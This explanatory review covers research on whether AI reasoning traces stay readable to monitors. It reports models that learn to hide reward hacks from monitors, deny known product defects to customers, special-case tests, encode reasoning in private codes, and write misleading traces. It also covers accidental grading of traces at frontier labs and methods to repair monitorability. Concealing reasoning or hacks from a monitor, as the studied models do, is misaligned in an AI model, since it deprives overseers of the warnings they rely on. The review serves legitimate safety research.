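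Before this training, the model told customers about a defect 98.8% of the time and denied it 0.7% of the time. Afterwards it disclosed the defect in only 17.3% of conversations, denied it in 55.6% and refused to answer in 27.1%. The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. (A later round of training to make the traces more informative brought that figure up to 93.1%.)

This result is striking because the model had only read about a monitor, and nobody had trained it against one. But the 39.5% figure has no useful baseline. The original model denied defects too rarely for its recall to mean much, and the first batch of documents alone might have produced denials that were hard to spot. To isolate the effect of the monitor documents, we would have to compare this model with one that read only the first batch. The monitor documents were also unrealistically concentrated. Ordinary training data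 contains plenty of writing about how developers monitor AI systems, but it is scattered and seldom addresses the specific behaviour the model is learning.

### Is the rule too weak, or does the penalty get too much blame?

A developer who never penalises a trace can still end up with traces that reveal very little. One conclusion is that the rule is too weak. Mowshowitz's version permits training only on the final output. It would rule out the length penalty, which acts partly on the trace, but would allow Yan and Hewitt's faulty rewards and the penalties on outputs. It doesn't cover documents about monitors.

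The other conclusion is that the penalty matters less than people suppose, because traces were already becoming uninformative without it. This fits the Lean4 results, where the unpenalised traces were close to useless, but not the MBPP results, where the penalty reduced recall by at least 52 points. The BigMath results could support either side. The penalty reduced recall by at least 24 points there, far less than on MBPP, but that was more than three quarters of the recall that remained without the penalty.

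The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Several groups found uninformative traces without a penalty, using different models and tasks, although most of the models were small and the rewards were often seriously flawed. The second conclusion is true only where traces already reveal little, and developers can't assume that about their own models. If a monitor already misses most hacks, a penalty can't make it much worse, but the developer shouldn't be relying on that monitor anyway.

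Developers may also be able to repair the damage more easily when no penalty caused it. A penalty rewards whatever gets past a particular monitor. Without a penalty, training doesn't directly reward traces for fooling a monitor, so a more capable reader or a different question might still recover the information. OpenAI found that asking a model about its behaviour after it had answered, and monitoring the reasoning it wrote in response, generally improved monitorability. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, almost none of the traces that had fooled the small monitor fooled the larger one. But the stronger monitor in Yan and Hewitt's experiment gained very little, and nothing on the judging task.

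For a released model, the causes are much harder to separate. If its traces become less informative from one version to the next, the cause could be a penalty on thoughts, a faulty reward, spillover or pressure to be brief. Finding out which would take another training run with the suspected cause removed, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

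## Do the results carry over to frontier models trained at full scale?

Most of the evidence about full-scale training comes from accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to keep reasoning traces from affecting the reward, but both let this happen by mistake while training models that they later deployed. These training runs were far larger than the laboratory experiments, but they weren't planned as experiments. Most lack a comparison run rewarded only for the task, so it is hard to know what the traces would have contained without the mistake.

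### How graders came to see the traces

Anthropic described its largest accident of this kind in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). Anthropic found the error in three groups of tasks: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

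Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists two other cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's traces in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

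Redwood Research thinks an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had graded some traces during training. It had built a system to detect graded traces automatically and found several cases in past training runs. The details here come from Redwood Research's May 2026 assessment of that disclosure, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used one of these graders in 1.5% of trajectories (complete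 attempts, including the trace and the output).

A grader that can see a trace may or may not penalise it. If the grader checks whether a spreadsheet adds up, it may give the same score whatever the trace contains. It might also mark an attempt down when the trace reveals a shortcut, which would unintentionally penalise the model's thoughts, or give a little extra for a trace that sounds diligent. The 8% and 1.5% figures measure only the share of attempts that graders could have affected in this way. Mythos Preview had about five times the exposure of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the training pressure on its traces could have been stronger or weaker, depending on how much the traces changed the scores.

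### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning, but its tests don't show whether it had a significant one. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model does an ordinary task while trying to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long traces, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The exposed traces might have contributed to this, but so might the new model's greater general ability. A comparison with Opus 4.6 can't separate the two, because the same error affected both models.

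In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's traces on maths problems with paraphrases, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that its maths traces contained no code that people couldn't read, but a model can pass this test and still leave things out of its traces.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely due to Anthropic's training. But he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Claude models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the output, and sometimes think in the output, which ordinary training judges. The effects of that training would then spill over into the trace.

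Models can also pick up habits from the traces of earlier models. Mythos Preview started by learning from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. If a model can inherit the habit of leaving such content out, the exposed episodes in its own training are only part of the pressure on what it writes in its traces.

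The clearest sign that exposure can matter comes from a small Google training run in which the reward had access to the model's thoughts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the Gemini 4 Argon safety card's description of the run, which was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% rarer.

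If hacking rose by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. This looks much more like hiding hacks than giving them up, and it happened in a frontier developer's own training system. But the result doesn't show what happens when graders see only a small share of the traces in a very large run.

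### Why OpenAI thought its models were unharmed

OpenAI investigated a case of that kind. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's argument has two main parts, one about the graders and one about the models.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace changed the graders' scores. Graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. This rules out a large effect. But if rewording the instructions changed 3% of scores, for example, an extra 1% of changes caused by the traces would be hard to notice.

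OpenAI also checked the models with its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI supported the argument with several experiments in which it deliberately put graded traces into training runs and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the traces sounded. The amounts it tried didn't change these properties, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties tested. But other properties could change at quite different speeds, and nobody had tested whether a model would stop mentioning a rare bad motive.

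The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that its evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models. That figure is one informed person's judgement rather than a calculation, and it depends a good deal on trusting OpenAI, which had not published the evidence behind some of its statements. The reviewer called the case "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company would select evidence in its own favour.

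Much of the remaining concern is that the training might have taught the models not to mention power-seeking aims or similarly worrying things. The reviewer put the probability of this at around 3%. If it did, the reviewer thought the models' traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, so a monitor could stop it. But developers would have lost a warning that the models had such aims. The models might also misbehave in subtle ways, or pass the problem on to later models that train on their outputs.

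### How large was the dose?

The reviewer gives a hypothetical case to show how this could have happened. Suppose that the model mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader gives a worse score in exactly those cases. The share of all trajectories in which the model gets penalised for the thought is then

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this case unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

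Even a share that small could have given the model plenty of practice at leaving out one particular thought, because the training run was enormous. The reviewer guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the average trajectory was 10,000 tokens long, a figure invented here for illustration, there were a billion trajectories. The affected grader would then have scored 15 million of them, and in 15,000 of those the model would have mentioned the aim and lost reward for it.

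The review also considers a grader that pays slight attention to every trace. Suppose that seeing the trace has a 1% effect on the scores. The equivalent amount of training in which the score depends entirely on the trace is then

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

This is meant as an upper limit. It assumes that whenever the trace changes a score, the score goes from the best possible to the worst, and that the 1.5% applies to all of the reinforcement learning. The true effect could be much smaller. The reviewer thinks that even if a 1% effect were ruled out, there would still be a notable chance of one around 0.1%.

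| Assumption | Equivalent tokens of full pressure |
|---|---|
| The affected scores depend entirely on the trace | 150 billion |
| The trace has a 1% effect on the affected scores | 1.5 billion |
| The trace has a 0.1% effect on the affected scores | 150 million |
| The trace matters only in the 0.1% of affected trajectories that mention the aim | 150 million |

For comparison, a laboratory run with 1,000 steps, 512 attempts per step and 500 tokens per attempt would penalise 256 million tokens of thought if it applied the full penalty throughout. The 1% case equals about six such runs, and the 0.1% case a little over half of one.

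The misprint therefore affects the reviewer's argument that, even after the training is scaled down to 1.5 parts in 10,000, what remains could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly it damages monitorability has used. That factor is correct for the 1% case but ten times too large for the hypothetical power-seeking case. The corrected amount is closer to the size of a modest experiment, which is still too large to dismiss, particularly since the pressure falls on a single kind of thought.

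### Does a weak penalty add up?

These conversions assume that a penalty with a hundredth of the effect, applied for a hundred times as long, does the same damage. The replicator equation, introduced earlier to explain why reform may come before concealment, shows why this could be true. Suppose that a model can write two versions of a trace, one that mentions a bad aim and one that omits it, and that both lead to the same output. If mentioning the aim costs an average of d in reward, then

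d/dt ln(p_mention / p_omit) = −d,

where the d on the right is the cost. After time t, the ratio of mentions to omissions has shrunk by a factor of e^(−d × t), so only the product of cost and time matters. A cost of 1 for 2 units of time and a cost of 0.01 for 200 units both reduce the ratio to about 14% of its starting value.

Redwood Research's reviewer expects this linear scaling for the simplest training methods with small updates, and knows of no strong evidence against it. The reviewer adds that frontier training teams probably know much more about this.

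The results may not carry over, and the error could go in either direction. If the developer uses a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour, the effect of a weak penalty on thoughts may stop accumulating. Suppose a mention in the model's thoughts lowers the reward by d, and the KL penalty has strength β. The policy with the highest reward then multiplies the original ratio of mentions to omissions by e^(−d/β), and further training doesn't reduce the ratio any more. With β = 0.1, d = 0.01 makes mentions at most about 10% rarer relative to omissions, while d = 1 almost eliminates them. A laboratory experiment with a strong penalty on thoughts could therefore overstate the harm from a weak one, even if both applied the same total pressure over training.

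Linear scaling could instead be too optimistic if the effects of a penalty generalise. In the story experiment by Skaf and colleagues, models that learned to avoid certain names also started replacing names that had never been penalised. A frontier model that gets slightly lower scores for admitting to ordinary shortcuts might similarly become less likely to mention more serious things. Rare thoughts about them would then disappear without the grader ever having scored one.

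### How an average can miss a rare thought

Suppose a model mentions a misaligned aim in 10 of every 10,000 traces before training and in none afterwards, and nothing else changes. A score averaged over all those traces would move by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice among the usual fluctuations. It wouldn't move at all if the tests never gave the model occasion to mention the aim.

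A targeted search is more sensitive. If 0.1% of traces contain the thought, someone who reads 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of finding no examples (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and someone who reads 3,000 has a 5% chance. Developers can have another model read many more. The reviewer thinks OpenAI may already know that its model didn't mention such aims during training, because its staff or automated monitors would probably have noticed if it had.

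A search of the finished model's traces is harder to interpret. If 100,000 traces contain no mention of a misaligned aim, the model may never have had one, or it may have learned not to mention it. Traces from earlier in training could help, but only if the model mentioned the aim before training pressure removed such mentions.

OpenAI's null result is good evidence that its accident didn't do the kind of widespread damage seen in laboratory experiments, where monitors lost most of their recall. The evidence is much weaker on whether the models stopped mentioning something rare.

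### What happens when silence gets cheaper?

The same amount of penalty could also do more harm in a more capable model. The earlier worked example assumed that a model hacks slightly less well when it doesn't write out its plan, and that disadvantage should shrink as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used maths problems to measure this kind of silent reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

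*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks to estimate the length of task it gets right half the time. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

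A simple formula shows what such a jump might do to the incentives. Say that a model with a silent time horizon of H minutes succeeds at a plan that needs t minutes of thought with probability

q = H / (H + t),

so that it succeeds half the time when t equals H. The formula is invented, and silent maths may be a poor guide to silent planning. Take a hack that needs 20 minutes of thought. A model with a 6-minute horizon can carry it out silently 23% of the time, and a model with a 40-minute horizon 67% of the time. If the penalty is 1 and the monitor flags 5% of unspoken hacks, the average payoffs are 0.18 and 0.62. Honest work that succeeds half the time earns 0.50. The same penalty favours reform in the weaker model and concealment in the stronger one, and the switch comes at a horizon of about 24 minutes.

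But a more capable model also solves more problems honestly. If its honest success rate rises from 50% to 90%, honest work again earns more reward than the unspoken hack. So greater capability doesn't always make concealment more rewarding on a given task. Concealment is more of a problem on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, which developers have good reasons to train on.

Silent reasoning also improves without any penalty on thoughts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. Lowering it is a basic aim of training on text, so developers can hardly avoid this effect while building better models in the usual way. *Hillclimbing perplexity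 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and reaches the same conclusion.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also help it reason silently. A current frontier model may therefore lose much less by not writing out its reasoning than the small models that Anwar and colleagues trained to fool a monitor.

### Can models control what they write?

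A model that can reason silently might still write incriminating thoughts in its trace, out of habit or because it is bad at controlling what it writes there. Until recently, there was encouraging evidence that models were bad at controlling their traces.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers gave 13 models questions from standard benchmarks, each with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

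OpenAI also found that larger models had more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, control fell more than tenfold during training. But the November study by Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text generated by other models. The effect seems to depend on the training, so developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning at full scale will make traces harder to manipulate and so give some protection against concealment.

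These tests are also an imperfect measure of whether a model can hide its motives, because following an instruction to avoid a word is a different skill from hiding a motive without being asked. A penalty can also remove a thought from a trace even if the model has no deliberate control over the trace. OpenAI warned that direct pressure on traces could damage monitorability even when control was low. It said it would report control over traces for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and repeated its commitment not to apply such pressure. GPT-5.4 Thinking turned out to be one of the models whose traces OpenAI had accidentally graded.

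Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that models' low control comes partly from the stock phrases that open their traces, so it isn't a fixed limit on what they can do.

Training a model to control the style of its reasoning can also have side effects. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write their maths reasoning in a particular style. They became less likely to disclose things in their traces unprompted, although the training didn't involve concealment or monitors. Their traces remained more informative about side tasks that took a lot of reasoning. A developer might well want a consistent style for traces that customers can see, and training for it could remove useful evidence even if the developer never penalised bad thoughts.

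Models can also leave important influences out of reasoning traces that they need to complete a task. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, small models made medical diagnoses that they couldn't reach without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned its influence. A misaligned aim could similarly tip the choice between two plans that both look reasonable in the trace. The researchers expect traces to be more revealing when the thing being monitored requires many consecutive steps.

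By December 2026, the evidence on control had become less reassuring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report that some are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. It also found that recent models more often got past a monitor that read only their actions, so developers can't rely on such a monitor when the trace is uninformative.

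GPT-6 Astra shows both changes. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that its traces are often shorter and leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also make its traces less revealing when it knows about a monitor or is told to evade one. Lower perplexity, a new architecture or ordinary reinforcement learning might each have contributed, so a penalty on thoughts isn't needed to explain these changes.

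OpenAI's reassuring result for GPT-5.4 Thinking predates this jump in silent reasoning. If a similar accident affected 1.5% of trajectories for a model like Astra, the exposure would be the same, but the model would lose less by not writing down the penalised thoughts.

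## Can thoughts be trained without teaching concealment?

Reasoning traces can lose information even when developers don't train them directly, so some researchers have tried training models to write more informative ones. This breaks Mowshowitz's rule as clearly as a penalty does, because it trains the model's thoughts, but it creates a different incentive.

A penalty on thoughts lowers a model's reward when its trace contains something bad, while a reward for informativeness raises it when the trace helps to predict the output. Suppose a model special-cases two tests and describes this in its trace. Omitting the description would raise the model's reward under the penalty but lower it under the reward for informativeness. The reward for informativeness does not by itself discourage the special-casing.

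### How the mutual-information reward works

Anwar and colleagues built such a reward for the three flawed tasks on which they had penalised thoughts. It needs no labels and no monitor. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, as it would anyway in this kind of training. The training program then calculates how probable each output was after its own trace, and how probable the same output would have been after each of the traces in the group. The score for attempt i is

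Î_i = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [(1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)],

where x is the prompt, z_i and o_i are the trace and output of attempt i, n is the number of attempts, and π is the probability that the model assigns. If the output would have been much less likely after the other traces, its own trace carried information about it, and the score is high. If any of the traces would have led to it just as easily, the score is zero.

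These invented figures are for the problem of finding the largest number in a list. Each row comes from a separate group of four attempts.

| Attempt | Probability of the output after its own trace | After each of the other three traces | Average over all four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hack: the trace announces the special-casing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.165 | 1.29 |
| Honest solution: the trace plans to sort the list, and the program does | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
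| Hidden hack: the trace describes a general solution, like the other three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the length of the output, multiply by a constant and cap the result. On MBPP they used a constant of 20 and a cap of 0.5. If each program in the table is 20 tokens long, the open hack and the honest solution both get the full 0.5, and the hidden hack gets 0.

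This can be enough to change which strategy gets the most reward. With the bonus added to the existing MBPP rewards (1 for passing the visible tests, and plus or minus 1 from the monitor), the open hack scores 0.5, the hidden hack 2, an honest success 2.5 and an honest failure 1.5. If honest work passes with probability p, it averages 1.5 + p, so it beats the hidden hack whenever p is above 50%. Without the bonus it averages 1 + p, which can never exceed the hidden hack's 2.

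Models trained on the correct reward solved 78% of the MBPP problems, comfortably above that threshold.

### Does it prevent concealment?

The next table compares training under the penalty alone with training under the penalty and the new reward. The figures are averages over the last 100 steps.

| Environment | Hack rate, penalty alone | Hack rate, with the new reward | Monitor accuracy, penalty alone | Monitor accuracy, with the new reward | Honest success, with the new reward |
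|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 72% | 12% | 28% | 89% | 71% |
| BigMath | 97% | 1% | 6% | 94% | 19% |
| Lean4 | 98% | 26% | 1% | 51% | 23% |

On MBPP and BigMath, the reward prevented nearly all the damage. In the BigMath runs with the Llama monitor, where one seed in three had ended in concealment without the reward, adding it kept hacking near zero. The reward did reduce ability somewhat, as models trained on the correct reward succeeded more often in every environment (78%, 24% and 34%).

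The Lean4 result is much weaker. The monitor was wrong about 49% of attempts, but only 26% were hacks, so it must have flagged at least three in ten of the attempts that weren't hacks. One reason may be that hidden hacks on Lean4 already scored fairly well for informativeness, so the models had less to gain by giving them up.

The strength of the reward also needed tuning. A smaller Qwen model kept hacking when the reward was too weak and wrote degenerate outputs when it was too strong. The best settings differed a good deal between models. The researchers could compare settings using hidden tests, but a developer who doesn't know what the hack is wouldn't have such tests to guide them.

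A more obvious approach is to reward the model whenever its trace leads a monitor to the right verdict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that MacDermott and colleagues got only limited and inconsistent gains from this. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little guidance about how to change its trace.

Yet when Anwar and colleagues tried a reward of this kind in the earlier experiments, it matched or beat the mutual-information reward. It added 1 when the monitor's verdict agreed with the true label and subtracted 1 when it didn't. On Lean4, it cut hacking to 6%, with monitor accuracy at 81%.

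The other rewards in those runs may explain the difference. On MBPP, an open hack earned 1 for passing, lost 1 for being flagged and gained 1 because the flag was correct. A hidden hack earned 1 for passing and 1 for a clean trace, then lost 1 because the monitor was wrong. Both totalled 1, while an honest success earned 3 and an honest failure earned 2. The true labels in effect made hacking score lower than honest attempts, whatever the trace contained. A developer with reliable labels could get much the same result by penalising hacks directly, so this success is weak evidence that rewarding monitor accuracy makes traces informative.

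### Can a model game the reward?

A model could try to raise its mutual-information score by copying its answer into its trace. On Lean4, 53% of traces contained the whole final output, compared with none under the correct reward. But deleting the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy there, and Anwar and colleagues think the models were mostly using their traces to draft the answer.

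The researchers also trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on science questions after telling it how the reward worked and how a model might exploit it. Another language model judged that gpt-oss-120b was deliberately gaming the reward in about 1% of attempts, and the trained model's average score rose only slightly. This is mildly reassuring, but the run lasted only 500 steps, and a strategy that is rare at that stage can still become more common with further training.

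Reasoning in a private code is a more serious problem. The model supplies the probabilities in the formula, so a trace that only the model can interpret scores as well as one in plain English. In the side experiment that rewarded models for misleading the monitor, the researchers added the mutual-information reward to five runs of the 3-billion-parameter model. One model stopped misleading the monitor, three still partly succeeded, and the fifth wrote reasoning that the monitor could not decode. The fifth run had by far the highest mutual-information score, even though the model could no longer do the task.

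Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, so that private codes would score badly. They leave this to later work because it would probably be harder to estimate and optimise.

### A constraint against private codes

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues tried using the reward to repair traces that other training had damaged. The repair used no task reward or monitor feedback, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. They gave the most informative quarter of each group of attempts the same score, which concentrated training on the weaker traces. They also added a constraint to discourage private codes.

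Suppose a model hacks on half of its attempts, writing "I will solve this properly" before every hack and "I will special-case the tests" before every honest solution. Its traces predict its outputs perfectly, but a person who takes them at face value is wrong every time. Limiting changes to the overall hack rate wouldn't prevent this, because a model could swap the meanings of the two sentences and still hack half the time.

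The constraint therefore applies to what the model does after a given trace. It compares the model's outputs after that trace with those of the starting model, using the chi-squared divergence:

D = Σ_o [π_new(o | x, z) − π_start(o | x, z)]² / π_start(o | x, z).

Training tries to keep D within a limit, ε. Suppose that after a particular trace the starting model writes an honest program 90% of the time and a hack 10% of the time. If we count only these two kinds of output, a shift to 80% honest and 20% hacks gives a D of 0.11. A shift to 10% honest and 90% hacks gives 7.1, far above the limit of 0.4 in the main coding experiment. The model can still write different traces, but the limit discourages large changes in what a given trace leads to.

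This discourages private codes without ruling them out. It also uses the starting model as the standard, so if that model already used a private code, the constraint would tend to preserve it.

### Repairing a model that conceals its hacks

The coding experiment started from a model that had learned to conceal its hacks under the MBPP penalty. Anwar and colleagues tested each version on 192 problems they had kept out of training.

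| Further training | Hack rate | Honest success | Recall | False-positive rate | Undetected hacks, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 62% |
| Mutual-information reward without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Mutual-information reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

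With the constraint, undetected hacks fell from 85% of attempts to 17%. Longer traces can't explain the drop, because rewarding length produced traces about as long, but recall was only 3.9%.

The unconstrained models look even better if we count only undetected hacks, but much of that improvement came from a loss of ability, since 69% of their attempts were neither hacks nor correct solutions. Their monitor also flagged a fifth of the attempts that weren't hacks. With the constraint, recall was somewhat lower, but the model could still write code and the monitor rarely raised false alarms.

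Even so, the monitor missed more than 60% of the hacks that remained. In 20 attempts at one problem, finding the smallest number in a list, the repaired models wrote 14 correct programs and 6 hacks, and the monitor missed all 6 hacks. In one of them, the trace described a general solution but the program special-cased the two visible tests, as the damaged model's programs had.

### Revealing a hack or replacing it

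A model can make its traces more informative in two ways. It can keep hacking and admit to it, which Anwar and colleagues call *revelation*, or it can stop hacking and write a trace that matches its honest work, which they call *replacement*. A developer would normally prefer replacement, but the reward doesn't favour one over the other.

One test problem was to write a program that converts degrees to radians. The damaged model's trace gave the correct formula, but its program only returned stored answers for 90 and 60 degrees, the two visible tests. One repaired model wrote the same kind of program, but first stated in its trace that it would handle only those cases. Another repaired model wrote a working conversion program.

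To find out how the models came to replace hacks with honest solutions, Anwar and colleagues swapped the models' traces. The damaged model solved 12% of problems after its own traces and 47.6% after traces from the repaired models, close to the 48.2% that the repaired models solved after the same traces. The damaged model could evidently write correct code already, and the repair mainly taught it to write traces that led to it. This suggests that if a model can't find an honest solution, it can't replace its hacks, and the reward can at best make it reveal them.

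The remaining hacks did become easier to detect. Almost all of the damaged model's hacks compared the input with a value from a visible test. For hacks of that kind alone, recall rose from 1.4% to 42.4%, so the improvement didn't come from a switch to hacks that are easier to spot.

### Repairing damage from documents and shorter traces

Anwar and colleagues also repaired Haskins and colleagues' customer-support model, which had learned to conceal product defects after reading documents about a monitor. Denials of known defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of conversations about real defects to about 2%.

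These averages come from only two runs, which ended far apart on denials (standard error 11 percentage points). Denials were lower earlier in the repair, at 14% after 500 steps, but rose again by step 700. Removing the constraint worked better here, since the unconstrained model disclosed every defect. The constraint ties the model to its starting behaviour after each trace, and that behaviour was part of the problem in this case.

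The method was less effective on traces that a length penalty had shortened. On one set of science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%. These scores are again a language model's ratings of the writing, not a count of misbehaviour caught.

### What about models that nobody had damaged?

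The tests on undamaged models are more relevant to ordinary developers, but they showed smaller gains. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on each of three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors then read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. The stronger monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64% to 75% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the others. The traces became slightly shorter, so the gains didn't come from giving the monitor more text to read.

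They also trained the undamaged gpt-oss-120b. Its accuracy on science questions stayed at about 50%, so the training did not appear to make it less capable. Before training, 42% of its traces had at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. After training, between 43% and 46% did, an increase well within the margin of error.

Training on traces might also teach a model to control them, which could help it hide things later. Anwar and colleagues tested this on the versions of gpt-oss-120b with shortened traces. The model followed instructions about how to write its trace 9.1% of the time before the repair, and 8.2% or 9.3% afterwards, depending on the budget for the constraint. By this measure, the repair had little effect on the model's control over its traces.

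### Teaching a model to state what its reward pays for

Yan and Hewitt took a less direct approach, which they call reward description training. In their experiments on faulty rewards, models reasoned about the prompt and ignored what training actually rewarded. Yan and Hewitt therefore added a description of the reward to the prompt during training, which did not require knowing in advance what was wrong with the reward.

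Yan and Hewitt first train a model in the usual way and save some of its outputs and rewards at regular intervals. Another language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They add each description to an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises that model's reward most. For one of the judging runs, the description they kept was that the reward favoured the Gemini answer regardless of quality, which was correct.

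They then restart training from the original model. Half of the attempts at each prompt include the description of the reward, and these tend to produce traces that mention the reward. The other half leave the description out, to provide a comparison. They compute the update as if every attempt were a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to mention the reward even when nobody has described it. The reward still depends only on the output.

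Across three models and three tasks, average recall rose from 0.18 to 0.85, and the intervention g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The g-mean² improved much less than recall because the monitor also raised more false alarms. Some of these came from how the researchers defined a hack. In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others. If a model wrote that it would produce a buggy program and the program failed every test, the monitor's flag counted as a false alarm.

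The monitor also raised some genuine false alarms. In the judging task, the correct reward favoured an even split between the two answers. Models trained on it learned to say so, and the monitor flagged some of them even though they were doing what the developer wanted.

The improvement also varied by task. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.38 on judging, but only from 0.16 to 0.25 on coding. In the length task, gpt-oss-120b broke the word limit in 45% of attempts, down from 100%, but its score fell slightly.

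Reward description training makes hacking visible but reduces it only slightly, from an average of 87% of attempts to 79%. A developer who reads that the reward favours incorrect programs would do better to fix the reward than to train a second model to report the problem. The method is more useful when the reward is hard to fix, but such a reward may also be harder to describe. The description generator was given a selection of outputs from five prompts, which was enough for a reward that was wrong almost everywhere, but it could easily miss a flaw that affects one task in a thousand.

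### How far do these methods weaken the warning?

These results are evidence against the broadest form of the warning, that any training on thoughts will teach a model to hide them. The mutual-information reward acts directly on traces, and in several experiments it made them more useful to a monitor and also reduced hacking. The evidence therefore doesn't support a ban on all such training, although there may be other reasons for one. Researchers disagree about how broad the rule should be.

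The narrower warning about penalties still holds, because on the same tasks and with the same models, the penalty alone produced concealment that the new reward had to counteract. The results also don't show that a developer should add a penalty and then offset it. On MBPP, undetected hacks made up at most 11% of attempts with the penalty and the new reward together, compared with at most 7.5% when nobody trained on the traces. Total hacking was far lower with both rewards (12% against 96%), which is a benefit, but the monitor may not have missed fewer hacks.

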